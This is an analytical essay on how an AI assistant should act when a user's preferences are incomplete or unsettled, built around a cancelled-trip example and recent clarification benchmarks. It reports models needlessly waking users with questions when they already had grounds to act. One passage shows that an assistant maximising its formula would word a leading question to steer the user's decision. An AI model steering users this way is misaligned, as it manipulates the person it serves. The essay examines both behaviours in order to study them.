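There is also a complication when she is awake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* distinguishes two people who decline to choose. One has two or more sets of values that pull in different directions. The other has a single set, but she can't tell options apart when their values are too close. The second person can also fail to respond to the refund. Suppose Mara notices a difference between two otherwise identical flights only if it exceeds £20. The holiday could then be worth £20 more to her than the flight, and she wouldn't notice. The £30 refund would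 put the flight £10 ahead, which she wouldn't notice either.

A larger refund avoids this. If Mara judges both plans on a single scale and can't separate them, they differ by at most £20, so a refund of more than £40 puts the flight more than £20 ahead and she should prefer it. The designer can therefore find the smallest refund that makes her prefer one of two otherwise identical flights, then test with more than twice that amount. If she is still torn at £50, a single scale with a £20 threshold doesn't explain it. But her threshold may plausibly be higher when she compares a flight with a holiday than when she compares two flights, and the test can't rule that out.

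### What her choices leave open

Many assistants never run such an interview and learn only from what people choose. Suppose Mara flew home after a cancelled event last year. Wang distinguishes three ways to arrive at a choice like this. She may have preferred to go home, she may have found the plans incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or she may have been torn at first and formed a preference by thinking it over. The booking is the same in each case, but an assistant that records "prefers to go home" is wrong in the second. In the third, the record is true from that day on, but nothing made it true before.

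More bookings help less than we would hope, even though someone who picks arbitrarily will pick differently on different occasions. Lemma 4 of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* explains why. It describes a person with two sets of values, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, who must choose between $x$ and $y$ although neither is better on both. She scores each option as $w\nu_1 + (1-w)\nu_2$, where $w$ is a weight, and takes the one with the higher score. The weight is never written down, so it varies from one occasion to the next. The lemma models it as a random draw from a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, with mean $t$ and strength $s$. The larger $s$ is, the less the weight varies.

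Let $d_1$ be the advantage of $x$ over $y$ on the first set of values, and $d_2$ its advantage on the second. She picks $x$ whenever $w d_1 + (1-w) d_2$ is above zero. For large $s$ the Beta distribution is close to a normal one, so this quantity has a mean of $t d_1 + (1-t) d_2$ and a standard deviation of $\tau |d_1 - d_2|$. Her chance of picking $x$ is then approximately

$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right), \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{t(1-t)}{s},$$

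where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This has the same form as a standard model of someone who has one set of values and makes random errors. The top of the fraction is the true difference between the options, and the bottom is the size of the errors.

To apply the lemma to Mara, we can read the two columns of her table as two sets of values that she holds at the same time. Rest and family make the flight home worth 10 and the holiday 0, while a taste for new places reverses these values, so $d_1 = 10$ and $d_2 = -10$. If her average weight on rest and family is $t = 0.525$, with a strength of $s = 25$, then $\tau$ is about 0.1. The top of the fraction is 0.525 × 10 − 0.475 × 10 = 0.5, the bottom is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and $\Phi(0.25)$ is about 60%.

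Imagine a second woman who has only one set of values. The flight home is worth 5.25 to her and the holiday 4.75, and she makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 when she compares any two options. Her choices look like this next to Mara's:

| Choice | Mara, with two sets of values | A woman with one set of values and random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flight home over the holiday | 60% | 60% |
| Flight home with the small refund over the holiday | 64% | 64% |
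| Changeable ticket over doing nothing | 100% | 84% |

An assistant that sees only whether they fly home can't tell the two women apart, and the refund doesn't help. It might naturally conclude that Mara slightly prefers going home and is careless.

The last row does separate the two women. The changeable ticket beats doing nothing on both of Mara's sets of values, so she always picks it, however her weight changes. The other woman makes errors on easy comparisons too. With enough choices of both sorts, the assistant could learn that Mara is inconsistent only where her values conflict. But this is evidence against her having a single set of values only if errors are the same size everywhere. Mara could always have one set of values and make bigger errors on harder comparisons, and the lemma's formula has exactly that form, because the errors grow with $|d_1 - d_2|$.

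The model also gives Mara an average weight of 0.525, which an assistant could estimate. Someone who believes in hidden wishes could call this her real view of how much rest and family matter, which would make going home her real preference. The model's three authors interpret it differently. On their account, the woman is fully rational and appears to make mistakes only because someone forced her to choose. The choices fit both interpretations, and the formula doesn't determine which is right.

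### Assistants that rank everything

Wang claims that systems that work by optimising can't identify incomparable options, however much they know about the person. He calls this the identification problem.

Such systems handle several objectives in one of two ways. The usual way is to give each objective a weight and add everything up. A self-driving car, for instance, chooses its path by combining safety, comfort and progress into a single score, with weights that engineers set by trying out scenarios. Any two options are then comparable, as they are under the single reward in an assistance game. The other way is to list the Pareto-optimal options, those that no alternative beats on every objective. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States, removed those that another rule beat on every objective, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

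Applied to Mara's two sets of values, the second method would remove doing nothing, since the changeable ticket is better on both, and keep the other three options. But it treats those three alike, whether she is torn between two of them, finds them equally good or clearly prefers one. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are Pareto-optimal if the cake counts as an objective, yet nobody finds the choice hard. Wang also rejects calling a choice hard when the system's probabilities are spread evenly over the options, because ignorance and equally good options also produce an even spread.

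He derives three failures from this. The first, which he calls the blockage problem, affects anyone who wants to align a system with several values, such as fairness and efficiency, because they must pick exact weights when no exact weights are correct. He points out that ethicists could agree on everything, including that several ways of weighing the values are permissible, and a system with one fixed set of weights would then not match their shared view. The untrustworthiness problem is that we might worry about an assistant that never finds anything hard, as we would worry about a student of Sartre's who found it easy to choose between staying with his mother and going to war. The unreliability problem is that we cannot tell from Mara's bookings whether there was a preference behind them.

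The second of these seems the weakest. Wang admits that nobody demands that ordinary software be capable of hard choices, and Mara may be happy with an assistant that buys tickets without agonizing over them. Blockage and unreliability don't depend on how anyone feels about the system, and they matter more as an assistant makes more unsupervised decisions.

Wang's proposed remedy builds on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a torn person to a jury whose members rank the options differently. Wang uses a group of reward models that give the objectives slightly different weights, and the system has a preference only when all of them rank the options the same way. Suppose Mara's assistant has five models, which put weights of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 on rest and family.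 They score the flight home at 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, and the holiday at 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4. Two models rank the holiday higher, two rank the flight higher and one has a tie, so the choice is hard. The refund of 0.2 breaks the tie but leaves the other four rankings unchanged, and only a refund worth more than 2 would put the flight ahead in all five. The group therefore passes the small-improvement test, as a torn person would. If the changeable ticket were among the options, all five models would rank it first, since each scores it at 7. The assistant can thus find the two plans incomparable and still know what to buy.

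The result depends heavily on which weights the designer picks. Five weights between 0.52 and 0.60 would have made the models agree on the flight home without any refund, though nothing about Mara would have changed. The weights are supposed to cover the trade-offs that are permissible for her, but finding out which ones are permissible is most of the problem. Wang notes that engineers already use a similar technique, robust optimisation, when they don't know the correct weights. He says the difference is that robust optimisation assumes one set of weights is correct, while his proposal assumes none is. So whether the models' disagreement indicates an unknown wish or an unsettled one depends on what the designer assumed when building them. Wang's proposal is an untested concept, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

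He concedes that his argument doesn't apply directly to language models, which Mara's assistant probably runs on. They predict text, and he thinks a model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona is imitating someone choosing, not weighing objectives of its own. He adds that even if we treat these models as decision-makers, no study has shown that they can identify incomparable options, because existing studies assume that every pair is either ranked or equal. One could train a model to label hard choices as people do, but he doubts this would work in practice, because few people know the difference between "equal" and "incomparable", and a small group of experts who do would not be representative.

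There are better reasons to think that language models escape the problem. Training a model with a single reward number ranks its replies, but doesn't force it to rank the options those replies are about. The reply "Neither is better for you, and a small refund wouldn't change that" can earn the highest reward. A model can also follow the test as a procedure, by asking Mara about the plain flight, adding £50 and asking again, and then reporting what she said. This requires no labels from the general public. Wang thinks that identifying a hard choice takes reflection on one's own objectives, so he would object that the model is only following a script, but the script may be enough for Mara's purposes.

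Models may not do this without a script. Hosseini and colleagues' results suggest that models often supply an answer where none follows, so Wang's pessimism may describe how current models behave even if it doesn't describe a limit on what they can do. But that experiment didn't test any model on incomparable options with all the information present, so it is only indirect evidence about his claim.

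### The same results, read as ignorance

Someone who believes there is always a hidden fact about what Mara would have wanted can accept every unfavourable result and still hold that view. If her files imply no answer, they can say she never wrote the relevant thing down. If good methods of prediction disagree, they can say that at most one weighs the evidence correctly. If her reply changes with the wording, they can say that some wordings mislead her. Even if she reports being torn both with and without the refund, they can say she may not know her own mind. Epistemicists take this view of hard choices in general. Wang disagrees and calls it a minority position, but doesn't try to refute it.

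The two sides can still agree on much of what the assistant should do tonight. If all the files are in and the methods still disagree when given the same information, further searching will probably not help, whether the answer is out of reach or doesn't exist. If a forecast drops from 60% to 25% when the wording changes, the assistant shouldn't treat 60% as reliable on either view.

The checks can also change the assistant's 50% estimate that Mara has a wish, but only with numbers that are hard to get. Suppose that when people do have a wish, the checks wrongly indicate that they don't in one case out of five. A designer could measure this rate by asking a few hundred principals to write down what they would want in various situations, hiding the answers from the assistant, and counting how often the checks indicate no wish. Suppose also that when people have no wish, the checks indicate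 this in four cases out of five. If the checks indicate that Mara has no wish, the chance that she has one falls from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. The assistant would then give a 12% chance to her wanting to go home, 8% to her wanting to stay, and 80% to the third column, where there is no fact about what she would want.

The four out of five is a guess, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it, because that would require cases in which people certainly had no wish. A principal can say that she hadn't made up her mind, but someone who believes in hidden facts will answer that she had a wish and didn't know it. If the figure were two out of five, Mara's chance of having a wish would fall only to 33%, and if it were one out of five, it would stay at 50%. Someone who is certain that there is always a fact starts at 100%, and no result of the checks can lower that.

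## Asking the principal

After the four checks, Mara's assistant still can't tell whether the chance that she has a wish is closer to 50% or 20%, because one figure in the calculation is a guess. If it can wake her and ask, it may not need to know which. But asking would make her lose some sleep, and her answer would make no difference to some decisions.

### When every answer leads to the same action

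Suppose the organisers will refund the conference fee to anyone who fills in a form tonight. Mara would want the money whether she flew home or stayed on, so the assistant should fill in the form and let her sleep. On the hidden-fact reading, filling in the form is right whichever wish she has, and on the no-fact reading, it is right on every admissible completion. This applies the rule from Li and colleagues in the first section, that an assistant should act without asking if some action is acceptable on every completion.

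How often the rule lets the assistant act depends on what counts as acceptable. If only the best option will do, the assistant has to ask Mara. If she has told it that anything worth at least 7 out of 10 is fine, the changeable ticket is acceptable on both completions, so the assistant can buy it. Someone therefore has to set the standard before the assistant can apply the rule to her trip.

Li and colleagues tested whether language models follow the rule on four kinds of problem: dividing objects among people, scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment, and matching two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their partners. One thing is uncertain in each task, either a comparison in someone's preferences, the group's objective, or whether any option meets the constraints. The model has to act, ask about the preference, ask about the objective, or propose the cheapest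 permitted change to the constraints. The tasks come in pairs that share a source of doubt, but the doubt prevents action in only one task of each pair. A model that asks whenever something is missing therefore gets half of the preference and objective tasks wrong. Exact solvers, not a second language model, supply the correct decisions.

On 4,320 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.57% of the time, and it got both members right in 85.56% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on tasks where it already had grounds to act. Half the prompts were of that kind, so it erred on about 14% of them and on fewer than 1% of the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the same tendency, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted. An assistant with this tendency would wake Mara to ask whether she wants her money back, even though it already had grounds to act.

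Changing what the model had to write removed much of the problem. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, Astra's accuracy rose from 92.59% with the original prompts to 94.58% when the prompt spelled out what each kind of reply must contain, and to 97.59% when the model also had to supply evidence, such as the best action on each completion. Over the same steps, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 85.74% to 94.21%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 92.08% to 96.99%. The designer of Mara's assistant can easily do something similar by making it write down what it would do if she said "home" and what it would do if she said "stay" before it sends a question. For the refund form, the two lines would be identical, so the assistant would not need to ask.

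The fourth possible decision is easy to forget. If Mara has capped her spending at £100 and both plans cost more, knowing which one she wants doesn't help. The assistant should tell her the smallest increase that would cover one of them.

### What an answer is worth if she has a wish

When the two lines differ, the assistant needs to know how much an answer would improve its choice. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* gives the standard formula. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the question, $o$ the answer and $U(y)$ the value of outcome $y$ to the user, then the value of asking is

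$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h].$$

The first term is the value the assistant expects if it chooses after hearing the answer, and the second is the best it can expect if it chooses now. Assume that Mara has a wish and reports it truthfully. If she says "home", the assistant books the flight, and if she says "stay", it books the holiday. Either booking is then worth 10, so the first term is 10. The best it can do without asking is the changeable ticket at 7, so the answer is worth 3.

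We then have to subtract the burden of asking, measured on the same scale. A burden of 2 means that Mara would be as content with a plan worth 8 that she slept through as with a plan worth 10 that she was woken for. Asking is then worth 8, more than the ticket. If the burden is 4, because she took a sleeping pill and has a meeting the next morning, asking is worth 6 and the assistant should buy the ticket instead.

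The value of the answer depends on how good the alternatives are. If there were no changeable ticket, the best option without asking would be the flight home, worth 6, and an answer would be worth 4. The value also depends on how much the assistant already knows. If it were 90% sure that she would want to go home, the flight would be worth 9 and an answer only 1.

A forecast can thus replace the question. Suppose the assistant can predict Mara's wish correctly 90% of the time, whichever wish she has. Booking whatever it predicts is worth 9, while asking her is worth 8 after subtracting 2 for the question. Any forecast that is right more than 80% of the time would beat asking. On the hidden-fact reading this isn't odd, since the forecast and the question both measure the same thing, and the forecast is less accurate but has nothing subtracted for using it.

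Badly worded questions also get less accurate answers. The two leading messages from the section on the reasons for each reading show this, if we still assume that 60% of people like Mara want to go home. If she says yes to "Shall I get you home?", there is only an 80% chance that she wants to go, so the flight is worth 8. A "no" is reliable and leads to a holiday worth 10. Since 75% say yes, the average is 8.5. When asked "You have the week free. Stay on?", three quarters say they'll stay, but nearly half of those would rather go home, so the assistant should choose the changeable ticket for them. The average is 7.75. Not asking gives 7, so the questions add 1.5 and 0.75. Neither justifies waking her, which lowers the value by 2. An assistant that took the replies to the second message at face value would average 6.5, which is worse than not asking.

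### Estimating the value with a language model

No real assistant starts with a table like Mara's. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) to estimate the numbers during the conversation. It needs no training but makes many calls to a language model.

After proposing and weighting candidate intents, as the first section described, REVOIR estimates the value of acting. A language model proposes one or more actions and scores each against every candidate intent, and REVOIR keeps the action with the highest weighted average. For Mara that would be the ticket, at 7. To estimate the value of asking, the model drafts several questions. For each question, REVOIR draws a candidate intent according to its weight and has the model reply as a user with that intent. It then updates the weights, picks the best action again and records its score.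 The average score over many simulated replies is the value of the question. REVOIR then subtracts a penalty for the words the user has to read and write. In the question-answering test below, messages carried no penalty up to a word budget, and the penalty then rose until it equalled the value of a perfect answer at twice the budget. If the best question is still worth more than acting, REVOIR asks it, waits for the real reply and starts again.

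Many earlier methods choose the question that most reduces the assistant's uncertainty. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether Mara prefers confirmations by email or by text. Asking would remove that uncertainty completely, but she would gain almost nothing, so REVOIR would score the question near zero.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran two tests, one of which used ambiguous questions from a set of 2,000. A language model played a user who had one meaning of each question in mind. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the versions that tried to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Models that only reasoned step by step asked very little and were less accurate, and raising their reasoning effort above "low" made them ask even less. Li and colleagues found the opposite fault in other models on other kinds of problem, so a designer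 can't assume that a model errs in only one direction.

The other test was cooking in a simulated household for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of preferences for users it had no examples of and 58.8% for users who were among its examples. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Asking at every opportunity did about 6 points worse than REVOIR. The users in both tests were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useless by itself but makes a second one useful.

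REVOIR can also take later corrections into account. Suppose the assistant books Mara's flight home now, and she can have it swapped for the holiday when she lands but would lose 3 points. There is a 40% chance that she'll want the swap, so booking now is worth 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 8.8, compared with 8 for waking her. In the ambiguous-question test with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it afterwards, while the other methods needed more.

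### When the question makes up her mind

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the burden of asking, a question never lowers the expected result. Whatever Mara replies, the assistant can still do what it would have done without asking, so on average it does at least as well. Their proof assumes that the question changes only what the assistant knows and not the value of any action.

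On the no-fact reading, asking Mara "Home, or stay on?" breaks that condition. Before she replies, nothing about her makes the flight worth 10 rather than 0. When she decides to go home, it becomes worth 10. So asking her changes the values in the table as well as what the assistant knows about them.

It may still be a good question. The changeable ticket is worth 7 on both completions. If the assistant asks, Mara's decision leads to a plan worth 10 whichever way she decides, and subtracting 2 for asking leaves 8. This calculation doesn't depend on the 60% or on the chance that Mara already has a wish, because she will either report her wish or make up her mind. So if the question is neutral, the assistant doesn't need to know whether that chance is 50% or 20%.

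She may be unable to decide, though. Suppose that in a share $q$ of cases she replies "no idea". The assistant then buys the ticket and has woken her for nothing. Asking is worth $10 - 3q - 2$, which is more than 7 only if $q$ is below one third. The no-fact reading gives some reason to expect a higher $q$, because making a decision at 3 a.m. is harder than reporting one.

The readings differ on how the assistant should use the forecast. If Mara has no wish, a forecast that she would say "home" 90% of the time does not make the flight worth 9. The flight is still worth 10 on one completion and 0 on the other, because the forecast concerns a decision she hasn't made. Only the ticket, at 7, and the question, at 8, then have definite values, so the assistant should ask. On the hidden-fact reading, it should have trusted the forecast and let her sleep. Mara wouldn't want to decide everything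 herself, and the penalty for asking should reflect that. She can set a high penalty for questions about seats and a low one for questions about how she spends a free week.

The readings also differ on how to word the message. The table below gives the average result of each message before subtracting the cost of asking. For the no-fact reading, it assumes that Mara always reaches a decision.

| Message to Mara | If she has a wish | If her reply settles the matter |
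|---|---|---|
| "Home, or stay on?" | 10 | 10 |
| "Shall I get you home?" | 8.5 | 10 |
| "You have the week free. Stay on?" | 7.75 | 10 |

The right-hand column is the same throughout because every reply creates a wish that the assistant can satisfy. The formula therefore gives the assistant no reason to avoid a leading question and can even favour one. Suppose the last seats home are expensive, so the flight is worth only 8 even if Mara wants it. The neutral message leads to "home" 60% of the time and is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8. "You have the week free. Stay on?" leads to "home" only 25% of the time, so it is worth 9.5. An assistant that maximises the formula would therefore talk her into staying. If she already has a wish, the leading message is worth only 7.25, which is a reason to word the question fairly. On the no-fact reading, that reason disappears, so the designer has to supply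 a rule instead.

Wording can have a large effect on people's choices. In the best-known experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble that would save the same number on average. When they described the same programme as letting 400 people die, 22% chose it.

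A rule for fair wording could require the message to name both plans, give each about the same amount of space, and put them in random order. The plan that comes first would still have an influence, but the assistant wouldn't choose which plan that is. The designer also has to treat some actions as messages. Booking the flight home and telling Mara "I've booked you home, tell me if you'd rather stay" favors going home, much as "Shall I get you home?" does. Even if it seems efficient, she has to undo something in order to disagree.

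### Examples and explanations before the question

If Mara has to build her answer, she is like the people Fischhoff describes who have only basic values, and she needs something to build it from. If the assistant just asks "Home, or stay on?", her reply might depend on whether she happens to remember that the city is near the coast.

*Beyond expert users* applies this idea to shopping. Its model of the user, COPREF, borrows three categories from economics. Buyers can easily form a view on some product features, such as price, so an assistant can ask about them. With others, people know what they like only when they see examples. A third kind needs explaining, such as a choice between two fabrics the buyer has never heard of. In Mara's case, her latest acceptable arrival time is the first kind, the coast is the second, and whether her insurance covers a week's holiday after a cancellation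 is the third.

To test the model, the researchers had 25 people shop for a sweater in a simulation. For each of ten features, people could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody could state all ten preferences right away. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. The same feature was easy for one person and hard for another, so a designer can't decide in advance which questions need examples.

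The study is small, and it counted any answer people typed into the box as a "preference". It didn't test whether people would have given the same answer after seeing different examples, which is what the two readings disagree about. Someone who saw three cheerful photographs of the coast might have formed a preference for it, while someone who saw three photographs of the same coast in the rain might have formed the opposite preference, and both would have counted towards the 85%.

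A larger experiment on custom social media feeds has the same limit but a better comparison. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe the feed they wanted on BlueSky. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, the topics it should cover and the kinds of post they wanted, and offered examples and awkward cases they hadn't thought of. The others got similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone. Each description was used to produce a feed of real posts. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their first description and 23% were neutral. Among those who worked alone, preferences split almost evenly, so making a second attempt didn't explain the gain.

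Popowski and colleagues compare their interviewer to a librarian, who learns to treat a reader's first request as provisional and to work out with the reader what they want. They also describe people's first thoughts about a feed as fragmented and unstable. That description is closer to the no-fact reading than to the view that people already have a wish that the right question would reveal, but the results fit either. The interviewer may have brought out tastes that people already had or suggested tastes that they then adopted, and people would like the resulting feed in both cases. Telling these apart would require having two interviewers that offer different examples interview the same person, then comparing the feeds.

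Language models rarely explain anything before they ask. The COSHOP benchmark, also from *Beyond expert users*, tested five models as shopping assistants in three shops (clothes, films and books), with 100 simulated COPREF users in each. A model could talk to the user for up to five turns, search the catalogue, and recommend five items. It scored a point only if the user picked the right one, and the user could do that only after learning about the features that set it apart. No model scored above 56% in any shop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the full list of preferences at the start, and 27.6% when it had to help the user form them.

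The transcripts show why. The models asked plenty of questions and showed some examples, but in the typical conversation they explained nothing. When they did show an item, they tended to repeat features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's item descriptions with complete ones, its score rose from 36% to 46%. The models dated from early 2026 or before. Each simulated user had one right item from the outset, so the figures are weak evidence about users with no settled wish. But describing the options properly is the remedy whether the user's wish is unknown or unsettled.

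For Mara, a good message might read: "The conference is off. There's a flight home tonight for £180, which gets you back for the weekend. Or you can keep the hotel until Sunday for about the same, and the coast is an hour away by train. Home, stay, or is either fine?" This takes her a few more seconds to read than "Home, or stay on?", and it could be fairer still, because it suggests something to do if she stays but not if she goes home.

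If the assistant insists on "home" or "stay" and Mara has no preference, she will make one up to get rid of the question, and the assistant will record it as a fact about her. The last option in the message, "either is fine", avoids this and lets the assistant book the cheaper plan. That answer doesn't prove that she finds the two equally good, because people also say it when they are torn or too tired to think. If she says "I don't know yet", the assistant should book the changeable ticket instead.

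### When to ask, and how many questions

An answer is worth less once the assistant has acted on a guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) model this by setting an upper limit on the answer's value. If an answer would have been worth 3 at the start, and half of the steps taken so far depended on it, it is now worth at most 1.5. They tested the idea in more than 6,000 runs on 84 task variants, removing a piece of information from each task and giving it to the model at a fixed point without waiting for the model to ask.

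The clearest results came from short tasks with software tools. The table gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, for tasks that lacked a goal (what to produce) and tasks that lacked an input (which data to use).

| When the missing information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
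| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A late answer about the goal was nearly worthless, while one about the input lost its value more slowly. But these columns rest on only 18 and 28 combinations of task and model. In a set of simulated office tasks, which the models mostly failed, the timing of information about the goal made no clear difference. In a set of programming tasks, even information that arrived 90% of the way through left the models better off than none, which contradicts Gulati and colleagues' claim that asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking. The safest lesson is that the assistant should settle the goal before it starts. It should ask Mara "home or stay" before it books anything, and leave the question of the aisle seat until it knows there will be a flight.

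Left to themselves, models ask late or not at all. In 300 sessions on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% and, on average, first asked 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but finished fewer tasks (3% compared with 11%), though the two models differ in many other ways. Newer models may behave differently.

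Asking Mara now would mean waking her, a drawback that these experiments didn't include. She will be awake in a few hours, and the changeable ticket in effect lets the assistant ask her then, at a loss of 3 points. If she already has a wish, she'll report the same one at either time, so the assistant only needs to weigh those 3 points against waking her. If she has to form one, she is also likely to make a better-considered decision later.

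The evidence favours asking a few good questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed some of the details from bug reports for open-source software, then let a model question a simulated user before a coding agent attempted the repair. The agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs without questions and 41.6% when given the complete report. When GPT-5 asked the questions, 5.1 on average, the agent fixed 35.6%. When CLARITI, a much smaller model they trained for the purpose, asked 3.0 on average, the agent fixed 36.8%. Across the question sets they examined, the success rate levelled off as the number of questions grew, and the user could answer a smaller share of them.

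Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI to ask about things that matter to the repair and that a user could plausibly know. When they dropped the second requirement from the training, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions. The answerable questions tended to be about small, concrete things, such as an error message or a version number, whereas the unanswerable ones were about the inner workings of the software. Similarly, Mara can say whether she has to be home by Saturday, but not how much weight she gives to rest as against new places on a scale from 0 to 1, even though that number would be useful to the assistant.

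*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* reports similar results with real people. In its preregistered study, 76 people tried to recreate a picture by describing it and answering an assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With an assistant trained to ask valuable questions, they answered 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90, finished sooner (about 440 seconds against 534) and got closer to the picture. They read and wrote more words per exchange, so the training led to fewer but longer questions. The picture stayed in front of them throughout, so the study tests the case that best suits the hidden-fact reading. The paper acknowledges that delegation often involves preferences that are uncertain or still changing, and decisions that users want the assistant to make.

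After Mara has answered, the assistant needs a new reason to ask her anything further. In COSHOP, 20% of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said clearly. Asking "Are you sure you want to go home?" wastes a few seconds if Mara wanted to go home all along, but if she has only just made up her mind, it may undo her decision and waste the first question too.

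## Choosing and hedging without an answer

Mara has switched off her phone, the airline doesn't pass on messages, and the fares in her table expire in an hour. Her assistant has to choose without hearing from her.

On the hidden-fact reading, this is an ordinary decision under uncertainty. If there is a 60% chance that she would have wanted to go home, the changeable ticket scores 7 on average and the flight home scores 6, even though the ticket is second best in both columns. The flight home loses 10 points if she would have wanted to stay, so it loses 4 on average. The holiday loses 6 on average, and the ticket loses 3 whatever she would have wanted. A hedge is worth choosing when its certain loss is smaller than the average loss from the best gamble.

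Philosophers often illustrate this with a doctor who has three drugs. One will partly relieve the patient's condition. Of the other two, one would cure it and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe the first drug, despite knowing that it isn't the best one. Looking for the option most likely to be best is therefore a mistake. The assistant should likewise buy the ticket, even though it has no chance of being best for Mara and the flight home has a 60% chance.

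### Resolving the matter one way

On the no-fact reading, there is nothing for these averages to average. In his 2014 paper, Williams instead finds the best option on each completion separately. The assistant may take an option if and only if it is best on at least one completion. Williams borrows this rule from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, who named it Caprice. The flight home is best on one of Mara's completions and the holiday on the other, so the assistant may book either. It may not buy the changeable ticket, which is best on neither.

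Williams accepts this consequence and illustrates it with a patient on the border between life and death. The doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a cheap one that works moderately well, or no treatment. If the patient were definitely alive or definitely dead and the doctor didn't know which, the cheap treatment could be a sensible hedge, because it might help and would waste little. But if the facts don't settle whether the patient is alive, the expensive treatment is best on one completion and no treatment is best on the other. The doctor must then choose one of those two and may not give the cheap treatment.

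This seems harsh, but there is an argument for it. If the assistant books the flight home, anyone who complains that it should have booked the holiday has to claim that Mara would have wanted to stay, and nothing about her supports that claim over its opposite. If it buys the ticket, anyone can complain without saying which she would have wanted, because a better option was available on either completion. Mara might answer that she would rather lose 3 points than risk losing 10. But on the no-fact reading she ran no such risk, because the assistant could not have been wrong about her wish.

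That reply works for the patient, since nothing that happens later will settle whether the patient was alive. Mara, however, will decide when she lands in a few hours, so a 60% forecast of her decision is a real probability even if she has no wish now. If the plans have to suit the wish she will have on landing, the flight is worth 6 and the ticket 7 on either reading. This argument assumes that her decision won't depend on what the assistant has booked. If she lands to find a flight home waiting, she may settle for home. The argument also doesn't help when the principal will never decide, as when the assistant is winding up the affairs of someone who has died. Williams's rule applies most naturally to cases like that.

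Caprice allows the assistant to book the flight home every time it meets such a case. Williams wants people to vary their choices when no fact settles which option is best, so he adds a rule called Randomize. Under this rule, the chooser picks at random, giving each option a chance equal to the share of completions on which it is best. With Mara's two completions, the flight and the holiday each get a 50% chance.

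Williams distinguishes picking at random from tossing a coin. A coin toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on each completion, while the best option on each is worth 10. The toss is therefore best on neither completion, so the assistant is not allowed to use it, even though picking at random leads to the same bookings with the same chances. He finds this result puzzling but defends it. Someone who picks at random has made up their mind, at least for the purposes of acting, and must act consistently afterwards, while someone who tosses a coin is trying to stay neutral. The distinction is hard to apply to software. A language model usually chooses its words using random numbers, so its "pick" may already be a coin toss. But a designer can check whether the assistant's later bookings fit the earlier one.

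### Preparing for the worst completion

A worst-case rule ranks each option by its lowest score on any completion. The ticket's lowest score is 7, doing nothing gets 5, and the flight and the holiday both get 0, so the assistant buys the ticket. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule of this kind for people with imprecise beliefs, but he applies it only to options that are best on at least one of the views they are open to. With that restriction, the rule wouldn't help Mara. It would exclude the ticket, which isn't best on any completion, and leave the flight and the holiday tied at 0.

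The unrestricted rule gives a sensible answer for Mara's table but can be absurdly cautious. Suppose the changeable tickets have sold out, and the flight home would score 4.9 instead of 0 if she would want to stay. Under the rule, the assistant would now do nothing, which scores 5 either way. It would lose 5 points on one completion to gain 0.1 on the other.

The worst-case rule also needs more information from the scores than Caprice does. Caprice uses only the order of the options within each column, so the designer could triple every score in one column without changing the result. The worst-case rule compares scores between columns, so a 7 has to stand for the same amount of satisfaction whether Mara would want to go home or to stay. There may be no fact about Mara that settles how the two columns compare.

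### Two completions or a range of weights

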